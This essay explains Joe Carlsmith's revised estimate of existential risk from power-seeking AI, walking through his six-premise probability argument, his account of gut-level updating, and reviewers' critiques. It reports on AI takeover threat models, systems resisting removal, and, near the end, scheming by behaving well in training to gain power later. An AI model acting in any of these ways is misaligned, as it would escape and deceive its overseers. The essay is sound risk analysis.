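# Why Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI from 5% to above 10%

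## The 2021 report, its 5% figure and the 2022 note

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who in 2021 was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose funding areas include research on the risks of advanced AI. In April of that year, Carlsmith released a long report on the risk that AI systems might seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently take it from humanity. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a short note to the report, saying that the estimate was now above 10%. Carlsmith did not give reasons in the note or update the figures for the steps that had produced the 5%, but offered an explanation for the change in 2023.

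In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out an argument that already worried many people as a series of claims, and gave each a probability so that readers could disagree with particular claims. The simpler idea behind the argument is that intelligent agents can transform the world, and building ones much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". Contamination from a nuclear meltdown does terrible damage but is passive, whereas an AI system with bad goals and good plans might try to evade efforts to contain it.

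Carlsmith argues that such a system, as a capable planner, would have reason to seek power because money, computing resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. He calls this instrumental convergence. One objection is that many intelligent humans have no great desire for power. Carlsmith replied that this depends on how hard the power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

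Carlsmith picked 2070 because many readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true. The date has no special role in the argument.

### What the terms mean

The report concerns "APS systems", short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as a planner, but its model covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith deliberately set the capability threshold below "superintelligence"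 or "human-level AI", since a system that excels only at hacking and copying itself could do a great deal of harm.

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour *misaligned* when it departs from what the designers intended because of a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that buys the wrong share by mistake is merely incompetent. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company. Not all misalignment threatens humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system running an electrical grid that, in certain storms, sends power to town A and cuts off town B. That is misaligned and possibly deadly, but it becomes a different kind of danger only if the system starts breaking into other computers or resisting its own removal. The report calls this misaligned *power-seeking*, or "PS" for short, which means gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems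 with the system's objectives.

A *fully PS-aligned* system would not do this on any input that physics allows, while a *practically PS-aligned* system does not do it on any input it will meet once deployed. The practical standard is much weaker, because a system with harmful latent tendencies can meet it as long as its operators keep it away from situations that would bring them out. Carlsmith's argument depends on the practical standard. This matters for his probability estimates, because he was far more pessimistic about achieving full alignment.

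Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using *existential catastrophe* to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Extinction would normally qualify, and so could a future in which people survive but have no say over anything important. Carlsmith described it more bluntly in a March 2022 talk, as an event that could destroy all the potential of the human species.

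### The six premises

Carlsmith gave each premise a *credence*, meaning a personal degree of belief expressed as a probability.

1. Timelines, 65%. By 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. This is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by several Open Philanthropy investigations, among them a model by Ajeya Cotra that put more than 65% on "transformative AI" by the same year.
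2. Incentives, 80%. There will be strong incentives to build them. Planning and strategic awareness look necessary or very helpful for much of the work people want done, though Carlsmith left 20% for the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems turn out to do it just as well.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It will be much harder to build APS systems that are practically PS-aligned than to build ones that are not, but that still look attractive to deploy. Current methods select systems by their measured behaviour without direct control over their objectives, which is worrying, but Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way.
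4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to deploy risky systems and to drag others along, while allowing that *warning shots* (smaller, visible failures) might prompt a correction first.
5. Disempowerment, 40%. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, so the step up is enormous, but a world that has let things go so far is already in a dire position.
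6. Catastrophe, 95%. The disempowerment will amount to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith admitted to having thought little about this one, but considered a permanent and unintended loss of human control very likely to ruin the long-term future.

Each credence after the first is a *conditional probability*, meaning the probability that its premise is true if all the premises above it in the list are true. Multiplying the six credences gives the probability that all six premises are true.

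| Premise | Credence, given those before it | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In 2021 he thought there was about a one-in-five chance that by 2070 APS systems would be feasible, there would be strong reasons to build them, and alignment would be a serious problem. If all three held, he thought a trillion-dollar failure was more likely than not.

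The probabilities can be multiplied because each is conditional on the premises before it. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise, a trillion-dollar failure, a 65% chance if the first three are true, and he remarks that accepting the second and third raises the probability "a lot". On his numbers, the unconditional chance of such a failure is 13.5%, plus the chance of one happening in a way the argument doesn't cover. Multiplying by the unconditional figure instead of the 65% would count doubts about the first three premises twice.

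### How firmly Carlsmith held the number

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and did not think the premises were precise enough for a prediction market. He used figures because a phrase like "significant risk" gives people nothing definite to disagree with.

The 5% is also a lower bound on the risk it describes, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 without all six premises being true. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, which brings the 2021 total to roughly 6% or 7%. Neither figure includes the risk of people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things, or of misaligned systems causing harm without seeking power. Both figures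 also cover only the period up to 2070, and would be higher for a later date.

When Carlsmith put pessimistic and optimistic values into all the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Moderate inputs can produce a range that wide, since six premises at 86% each multiply to 40% and six at 32% each multiply to 0.1%. Drawing the inputs at random from ranges narrowed the result somewhat, but Carlsmith noted that this method misses some of the ways the premises depend on one another. Even his central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He added that the variation towards higher risk might be more worrying.

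Versions of the report give different figures for the bottom of the range. The Google document in which Carlsmith first released the report has ".1%", and he repeated 0.1% when answering comments on the draft in 2021. Text versions of the later preprint have 1%. Neither version contains a note about a revision, and a lost decimal point would explain the difference, so 0.1% is the safer reading.

A more serious worry is that the method itself may commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. This is the alleged error of splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a cautious probability, and multiplying them to get a total that is far too low. Carlsmith considered two ways this could happen. First, people find it hard to fully imagine a world where the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as less connected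 to them than they are. Second, people are reluctant to give any premise a probability as high as 97%, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. He replied that condensing an argument into one or two steps has its own danger, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument in an appendix with only three premises:

- APS systems become feasible by 2070 (65%).
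- Practical alignment proves much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems (35%).
- Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.6%, which again rounds to 5%. A version phrased in terms of things going well gives about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, equivalent to about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The three-premise estimate of 4.6% supports the six-premise estimate of 5.1% less than it seems to. Carlsmith conceded that long familiarity with the six premises had probably shaped the answers, and said that the exercise did little to remove the biases. The two estimates are also slightly inconsistent. The three-premise version covers every scenario in the six-premise version and some others, so its total should be at least as high, but it is lower. The gap is trivial, but it suggests that the inputs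 are round-number judgements adjusted until they roughly agree, which is more or less how Carlsmith presents them.

Carlsmith also had two doubts about the argument as a whole. The story felt to Carlsmith like "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future have a poor record. The friends and colleagues with whom Carlsmith discussed these questions most were also already worried about AI. Both doubts are reasons for a lower estimate, whereas the multiple-stage worry is a reason for a higher one. Carlsmith tried, "hazily", to build the two doubts into the credences.

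### The notes of May 2022

*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 28 April 2021. *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (Soares, 2021) is a long critique with Carlsmith's replies inline. A collection of reviews, including the reviewers' own figures, came out in December 2021. Carlsmith added the notes in May 2022 and posted the report with them to the preprint server arXiv in June 2022.

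That version gives the new estimate in three places. In the abstract, directly after the 5% figure, Carlsmith writes that "my estimate here has gone up, and is now at >10%". The introduction has almost the same sentence. At the start of the chapter on probabilities, he writes more broadly that "my probability estimates – discussed in this section – have shifted", and puts the overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. The Google document also has the notes in the introduction and the probabilities chapter, with "draft" in place of the preprint's "report".

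The plural "estimates" implies that Carlsmith's credences for individual premises had changed along with the total, but he did not publish new ones. The original figures remain below the note, from 65% for timelines to 95% for catastrophe, and they still multiply to 5%.

The wording also leaves some doubt about which 2021 figure to compare with the new estimate of more than 10%. In the introduction, the note follows an estimate for scenarios in which all six premises are true, so the natural comparison is with 5%. In the probabilities chapter, the note refers to the overall risk from power-seeking AI, which the 2021 report put at 6% or 7% by including scenarios outside the premises. The estimate at least doubled on the first reading, but could have risen by as little as three or four percentage points on the second.

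The 5% figure was a point estimate, whereas ">10%" gives only a lower bound, as compatible with 11% as with 30%. That bound is the top of the 1% to 10% range within which Carlsmith's earlier estimate had varied with his mood. A substantial part of the range above 10% also falls within the range that his own optimistic and pessimistic inputs had produced in 2021.

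## Carlsmith's own explanation, and how much AI progress can account for

Carlsmith had announced the higher estimate two months before adding the notes. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* records a March 2022 lecture he gave in a series that Harvard Effective Altruism hosted. After going through his six credences from April 2021, he told the audience that his numbers had since gone up, "especially for premises two through five" (incentives, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment). He was now "at something above 10%" but hadn't worked out the new estimates precisely, which is probably why the notes don't contain any.

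One of his answers afterwards also helps settle which 2021 figure to compare with the new one. Asked how confident he was in the argument, he said his credence that all the premises were right was above 10%. In 2021 that credence was 5%, so it had at least doubled. However, he was answering a muddled question off the cuff, and he added that depending on his mood, the number could be 40% or higher, or "quite low". In 2021 his mood had raised his central estimate to about 10% at most.

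In the lecture, Carlsmith hardly explained why his estimates had changed, beyond a worry that a long list of premises lowers the total probability. He gave a fuller explanation in a May 2023 essay about why people become more afraid of AI each time they see a better system, even one they expected. He used his own 5% estimate as an example of this mistake.

### What 5% meant for a world with APS systems

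Carlsmith writes that he realised "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that the 5% was too low, and a footnote mentions the edit he made to say so. The problem was the probability of catastrophe it implied if APS systems became feasible by 2070. He had given them a 65% chance of becoming feasible by then, and the six-premise catastrophe can't happen without them, so the implied probability was 5% divided by 65%, or a little under 8%.

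On his 2021 numbers, Carlsmith should have expected to feel about 92% sure, once APS systems existed, that humanity would avoid this kind of catastrophe. But he didn't expect to feel nearly that sure when facing a machine that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, let alone billions of such machines. He expected to be very scared, and "more than 8% scared".

This fits what he had said in the lecture. The original calculation gives 8% if the first premise, about timelines, is certain, because the other five credences multiply to 7.9%. To consider 8% too low, Carlsmith must therefore have raised at least one of those five credences, and in the lecture he named premises two through five. If he left timelines at 65%, an overall estimate above 10% requires a risk of more than 15% once APS systems are feasible.

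Carlsmith's explanation covers why his estimate rose, but not why it rose by the amount it did. Someone who expects to be "very scared" could put the risk at 15% or 50%, and Carlsmith doesn't say how he got from the feeling to the new estimate. He was also recalling the change two years later, whereas the lecture dates from the period when it happened.

Carlsmith noticed another odd implication of his 5% estimate. People who think a claim is probably false should usually expect to become more confident of that as evidence comes in. His estimate therefore suggested that he would probably see the arguments for catastrophe fail over time and become less worried. It might even have meant that he was already about as worried as he would ever be. He doubts that he would have agreed to either prediction if asked in 2021.

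### Why the fear was missing

Carlsmith thinks he had accepted the argument intellectually but not at a gut level. When he first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed. The arguments later convinced him that the subject was serious, but he had trouble picturing it. When he thought about nuclear war, he imagined charred cities and poisoned ash, but AI risk made him think of nanobots, and he "wasn't good at imagining nano-bots". For years he treated this lack of feeling as evidence that he might need to be more sceptical of the argument.

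By 2023 he trusted that signal less, because he had seen how unreliable gut feelings are about things that are distant or unfamiliar. For example, young men went to war dreaming of glory even though they would have agreed beforehand that trenches are unpleasant, and people who know they will die are still surprised by a terminal diagnosis.

His own reactions to AI followed the same pattern. He had expected language models to improve fast and had no theory under which progress would stop, but trying one of the newest models still startled him. In April 2023 researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated town, and the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that humans live in a simulation too. But a friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so he had learned almost nothing new and his beliefs should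 hardly have changed.

The essay shows with an example how this can distort a probability. Suppose that someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model, and at 10% if the model turned out to be less impressive, their estimate today should be 42%:

(80% × 50%) + (20% × 10%) = 42%

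But with GPT-6 still far off, they don't feel the force of the first case and give it 20% instead of 50%. Their estimate comes out at 18%. They might then promise that, if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. That looks like a good deal now, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them. When the model arrives they are at 50%, the ticket is worth $50 to them, and they have to sell it for $30. (Nobody could collect on such a bet, as Carlsmith admits, but the example shows that the beliefs don't fit together.)

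All of this assumes that the later, frightened estimate is the better one, which Carlsmith himself questions. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Fear of AI might work the same way, in which case the calmer, earlier estimate deserves more trust.

He calls this "a judgment call" and sides with his future self, mainly because his future self will have far more data. He also thinks people can't grasp some ideas until they experience them. For example, he would trust a soldier over a journalist to know what a casualty is, even if the journalist has the accurate count. He thinks his present self should also defer to his future self if he meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected.

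The argument about data is weaker for the 2021 estimate than it first appears. By March 2022 Carlsmith had only imagined meeting an APS system, so his forecast of his own fear contained none of the extra information he expects his future self to have. The exercise could show that two of his opinions conflicted, but not which one was wrong. A reader who thinks 8% is about right could just as well conclude that Carlsmith was overestimating how scared he ought to be.

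### Whether a coherent believer could have doubled

Someone can change their mind this much without having made a mistake. A coherent believer's credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone at 5% sees a 60% chance of being at 10% next year. Even if every other outcome took them to zero, the average would be 6%, so they should already be at 6% or more. In general, a coherent believer gives at most a 1/x chance to their credence rising x-fold, which means at most a 50% chance of it doubling and a 10% chance of it rising tenfold.

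The rule limits the average change, but people can still predict the direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper should expect to become more confident. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the average change is zero.

Carlsmith borrows a more useful case from Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. You are in a boat on a river, 80% sure that there is a waterfall about two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your risk will rise to 10%, even though you still expect to survive. Otherwise (a 20% chance), you will see the sign and your risk will drop to zero.

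A person who expects advanced AI to arrive, and to turn out fine, should likewise grow slightly more worried with each year that passes without a long slump in AI research. This evidence alone can raise their estimate of the risk only as high as the risk they would assign if they were certain that advanced AI would arrive. For Carlsmith in 2021, that limit was 8%, which he later found too low. To go higher, he would have to learn something about how dangerous advanced AI would be, or change his mind about it.

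Under the rule, a rise from 5% to 10% could have had at most a 50% chance in advance, and only if the estimate would otherwise have fallen to zero. If it would otherwise have settled at 3%, the chance of reaching 10% was about 29%. Events with a 29% chance are common, so the doubling doesn't by itself show that Carlsmith's beliefs were incoherent in 2021. The conflict between his 8% and the fear he expected to feel is better evidence of a mistake.

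Carlsmith leans the same way. He asks whether he really received enough worrying evidence between the two estimates to justify the shift, and answers "Maybe". Elsewhere in the essay, he allows that evidence can build up without a person keeping track of it, for instance as the rest of the world starts to agree with them. The alternative he offers is "whatever, I was just wrong". In that case, he thinks it best to say "oops" and move to the better number, without worrying about how the jump makes his former self look. He warns against treating an old estimate as if it came with a complete set of predictions about one's future beliefs, since people don't have such a set.

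### What faster AI progress can explain

One possible explanation is that AI advanced faster than Carlsmith had expected. It did advance a good deal in the year after he released the report. In June 2021 GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on an OpenAI model. In December DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model larger than OpenAI's GPT-3. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that training on human feedback made its models much better at following instructions, and in February DeepMind said that its AlphaCode system wrote programs about as well as the median entrant in online coding contests. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 followed in April. In May DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures and control a robot arm.

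That spring, users of the forecasting site Metaculus also brought forward their predicted dates for general AI. In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, whose model had informed Carlsmith's 65%, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

Much of this happened too late to explain the change. Carlsmith's estimate was already above 10% in March 2022, before PaLM, DALL-E 2, Gato and Cotra's revision. The events he describes most vividly in the essay came later still: ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot's bouts of manipulation and blackmail, and the head of Microsoft declaring that a race had begun. These help explain why his gut-level worry grew in late 2022 and 2023, but they can't have caused a change he had announced months earlier.

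The arithmetic also supports this. The table shows how the six-premise total changes when some credences change and the others stay at their 2021 values. The altered credences are illustrative, not Carlsmith's own.

| Change to the 2021 credences | Chance that all six premises are true |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Timelines rise from 65% to 80% | 6.3% |
| Timelines become certain | 7.9% |
| Timelines and incentives both become certain | 9.9% |
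| Timelines stay at 65%, and premises two to five each rise by ten percentage points | 10.4% |

Faster progress bears most directly on timelines, but even certainty about timelines would leave the total well short of 10%, and adding certainty about incentives would leave it just under. So Carlsmith must have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises, unless the new estimate also includes the "percentage point or two" he had allowed for scenarios outside the argument. With that allowance, certainty about the first two premises would give roughly 11% or 12%. But his answer at the lecture was about all the premises being true, and he named premises two through five as the ones that had moved most, so there is little reason to rely on that allowance to explain the increase.

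The last row of the table also makes the revision look less dramatic. Raising the probability of each of four premises by ten percentage points is a small change of opinion, but it doubles the total because the probabilities are multiplied together.

AI progress could still have contributed through the later premises. When Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40%, one of his reasons for hope was that "50 years is a long time to make progress". The timelines premise is true whether APS systems arrive in 15 years or 45, but the earlier date leaves researchers much less time to work out how to control them. Rapid commercial progress might also strengthen the incentives to build such systems and the pressure to deploy them early. These effects are plausible, but Carlsmith doesn't cite any of them as a reason for the change. His remark that he had expected language models to improve quickly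 counts somewhat against them, because the 5% should already have reflected progress he expected.

### What Carlsmith has said since

In March 2023, Carlsmith (2023) announced an abridged edition of the report in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and quoted its conclusion. He again puts the risk at "greater than 10%", this time for humanity being permanently disempowered within his lifetime. He describes the premises in words, saying it is "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents will become feasible in that time, that he expects strong incentives to build them, and that it is "plausible" that each of the later steps goes wrong. "More likely than not" would be a strange way to describe near-certainty, which is another reason to doubt that timelines explain most of the increase in his estimate.

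In June 2023, the Future of Life Institute released a podcast interview, *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. Its published outline begins with predictable updating and then turns to abstract models and gut feelings, the main subjects of the essay from the month before. The outline does not mention the six premises or new figures for them.

By November 2025 Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to help design Claude's character. In a post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. This estimate is hard to compare with the earlier figures because it has no end date, isn't explicitly limited to power-seeking, and covers anything from 10% to 99%. Carlsmith could have written it without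 having changed his mind since 2022.

He does give a new reason for pessimism in the post. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligent AI, and the work left him more worried. He summarises the plan as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that controlling a superintelligence turns out not to need rapid, major scientific advances. Otherwise people would have to rely on weaker AI systems to make those advances, while struggling to check the results and without being sure that the systems weren't working against them. People couldn't learn from the most serious failures by trial and error, and companies and governments would be racing each other throughout.

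That argument is more specific than anything in the 2023 essay, and it directly concerns how difficult alignment is. But Carlsmith says this pessimism came from work he did long after his estimate had passed 10%. The post contains no new credences for the six premises and no further explanation of the 2022 change.

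## What the reviewers argued, and whether they moved him

Carlsmith had also received a good deal of criticism before he raised his estimate. Open Philanthropy had sent the draft report to outside reviewers and used a questionnaire to ask them for a rough probability for each premise, given the ones before it. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021), published on 16 December 2021, contains ten of the reviews and some of his replies. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

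Carlsmith later added more reviews to the post containing those ten: one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022, one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023, and a set by professional "superforecasters" in October 2023. These came too late to explain a change he had announced in March 2022.

| Reviewer | Published | Timelines | Overall estimate | Implied risk if APS systems become feasible |
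|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Dec 2021 | 85% | >77% | 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Dec 2021 | 77% | 65% | 57% |
| Neel Nanda | Dec 2021 | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Christian Tarsney | Dec 2021 | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| David Wallace | Dec 2021 | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Anonymous software engineer | Dec 2021 | 90% | 2% | 3% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dec 2021 | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | Dec 2021 | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
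| Anonymous computer scientist | Dec 2021 | >99% | <0.001% | <0.001% |
| David Thorstad | Dec 2021 | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Eli Lifland | Oct 2022 | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | July 2023 | 75% | 12% | 15% |

The last column is the product of each reviewer's credences for the premises after the one about timelines, where the reviewer gave them. The same product for Carlsmith's 2021 figures is 8%.

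Of the ten reviewers from 2021, seven gave estimates below 5% and three above it. The median was about 2%, so Carlsmith moved away from the typical reviewer. However, the mean was about 16%, because Soares and Kokotajlo were so far above everyone else. Someone who averaged the reviews would also have raised their estimate.

### The case that 5% was too low

The criticism began within days of the report's release. In the comments under the forum announcement, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, complained that effective altruists kept publishing numbers that were too low. For example, the careers charity 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe at 1% to 10% in 2017. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the risk of an existential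 catastrophe above 10%. He wrote that "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism", arguing that being unsure should widen a range of estimates rather than lower it.

Carlsmith replied that this didn't match what he had heard from the specialists he consulted, and that people who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be more worried to begin with. He also warned against giving high numbers to be cautious, as well as low ones to avoid sounding alarmist. In a survey Bensinger ran soon afterwards, safety researchers estimated the risk at around 30%, though with no 2070 deadline.

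Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, took on the numbers directly, using the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Practical alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% |

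Timelines explain little of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's 85% for timelines and kept his own other figures, his total would have risen only to 6%. Adopting only Soares's figure for alignment would have raised it to 12%, and adopting only Soares's figure for catastrophe would have raised it to 22%.

Soares expected alignment to take longer than the gap between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he didn't claim that it is harder than any problem people have ever solved. He compared hoping that it will be easy to hoping that new code won't have bugs. He also expected people to behave badly under pressure. For example, engineers might find a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans no longer showed up, and carry on.

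Carlsmith thought the head of an AI company who saw such a plan would react much more strongly than that. He expected researchers to have years to learn from systems that already posed the real problem in a weaker form, and he gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems "just do what you train them to do". He explained that he and Soares disagreed on many separate questions, and that he gave the hopeful answer more weight on each one, "and this adds up".

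They also disagreed about warning shots. Soares thought they would be rare, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone has to fall within a narrow range of ability. He also doubted that people would learn from one. The coronavirus had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he bet that it wouldn't even end gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous). Carlsmith found this "fairly compelling", but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he could readily imagine research bans, and countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters.

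Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose median date for APS systems was 2030, thought much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, and that there were many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. He gave a 95% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would lead to humanity's disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had listed only what must go wrong for humanity to lose. He listed what must go right for humanity to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that is competent about alignment. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%, though Soares stressed that these weren't his own figures. Carlsmith's appendix contains a version phrased in terms of survival, but it doesn't answer the objection, because in that version one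 thing going right is enough to save everyone.

Carlsmith found the idea helpful but denied that survival needs all three. People might cope with less than 20 years, for instance, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. If there is a 50% chance that all three are necessary, and survival is 90% likely if they aren't, the chance of survival is about 56%, not 22.5%. Carlsmith's own premises come closer to being necessary for the outcome they describe, since APS systems can't cause a catastrophe if nobody can build them.

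Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, made a related point after Carlsmith had already changed his estimate. Lifland argued that avoiding one dangerous system isn't enough, because more and more developers will be able to build another. He suggested asking how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", a position where nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a position matters, but thought that asking about winning in general would bring in other risks, such as people misusing aligned AI.

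### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate was low largely because of his method. People who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability of about 50%, which multiplies out to about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls in between. But his own figures don't fit this pattern well. If he had chosen probabilities this way, his three-premise total should have been much higher than his six-premise one, unless he was aiming for a number he already had in mind.

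Multiplying the credences is valid because each one is conditional on the earlier premises. "Multiple-stage fallacy" refers to three mistakes people can make in choosing what to multiply.

One mistake, which Carlsmith had raised himself in the report, is failing to update on the earlier premises when estimating the later ones. In the usual example, the political forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages in 2015 and gave him about a 2% chance of surviving them all. But a candidate who gets through several stages is probably good at campaigning, and so has a better chance in the rest.

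A hidden common cause can make two failures much more likely to happen together. For example, governments and companies might have a 50% chance of being incompetent, which would make two later failures each 90% likely, and a 50% chance of being competent, which would make each 10% likely. Each failure would then have a 50% chance overall. The chance of both would be 41%, rather than the 25% found by multiplying 50% by 50%, because the first failure is strong evidence of incompetence and raises the chance of the second to 82%.

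Carlsmith accepted this point. He suggested three common causes that might link his premises: a very fast jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he saw no obvious reason why alignment should be technically harder if AI arrives early or governments respond badly. He thought a good argument should make any strong common cause a separate premise.

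Carlsmith had also anticipated the mistake of being reluctant to give high probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't get more than 26% from six premises, however good the evidence. Soares found that he did this himself. When he quickly filled in all six of Carlsmith's premises, he got 69%, eight points less than he got with three. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he set his overall estimate at 65%, partly to correct for the fallacy. It is less clear that Carlsmith made this mistake, since he had given the sixth premise 95% and seems to have had real doubts about the others.

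The remaining mistake is treating an optional step as a required one. This criticism applies most to Carlsmith's second and third premises, because somebody might build APS systems without a strong incentive, or people might fail at alignment even if it is easy. He replied that almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes the other four premises, and he told Bensinger that he didn't think the exceptions made up more than about half of the risk, a much higher limit than the "percentage point or two" in the report. If the exceptions were half of the risk, his total would have been 10% without any change to the six credences.

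Carlsmith also defended splitting arguments into separate claims, as he had in the report. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires several unlikely events, so it should be split. He thought that even the simplest case for AI catastrophe contains three claims: advanced AI will arrive, alignment will be a real problem, and people will fail to solve it. Another commenter on the forum pointed out that good forecasters of world events often break questions down this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

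### The case that 5% was too high

Garfinkel (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, disagreed with Carlsmith most about whether alignment will be difficult, giving this a 15% probability instead of Carlsmith's 40%. He accepted that for most of the goals an AI could have, the best plan would involve gaining power. But he didn't think this shows that developers will find power-seeking hard to prevent.

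Garfinkel imagined a toy car that can switch its engine on or leave it off, and then choose a speed. Nearly every path the car could take requires the engine, so nearly every possible goal favours switching it on. But a trainer can soon teach the car to stay put by penalising it for switching the engine on. Adding thousands of speeds makes the engine useful for even more goals, but it doesn't make the car any harder to train.

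He also imagined an AI system trained in a building with only one fire exit, where the trainers penalise violence and the use of fire exits. In a new building, the system might use a different fire exit but still never hurt anyone. It would be misaligned, but not in a way that involves power. Carlsmith found the example useful and thought he needed to be clearer about which kinds of bad objectives lead to power-seeking.

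Carlsmith had used human evolution as evidence that training can produce unintended goals. Garfinkel replied that violence often benefited our ancestors, whereas developers would almost never reward it. He argued that before ordinary training could turn a helpful assistant into a conqueror, the system would probably have to go through a stage of clumsy power grabs, which its overseers would notice and punish. He allowed that a system that plans internally might get past this stage without the overseers noticing.

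Garfinkel thought it was still an open question whether making a safe AI is more like making a plane that doesn't crash or making trousers that don't explode. Someone could make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident.

Carlsmith called training directly against power-seeking "one of my main sources of optimism". He worried most that a system might behave well in training because it had worked out that this was the best way to get power later. Trainers would then be rewarding the scheming. He admitted this scenario was "a pretty specific kind of story".

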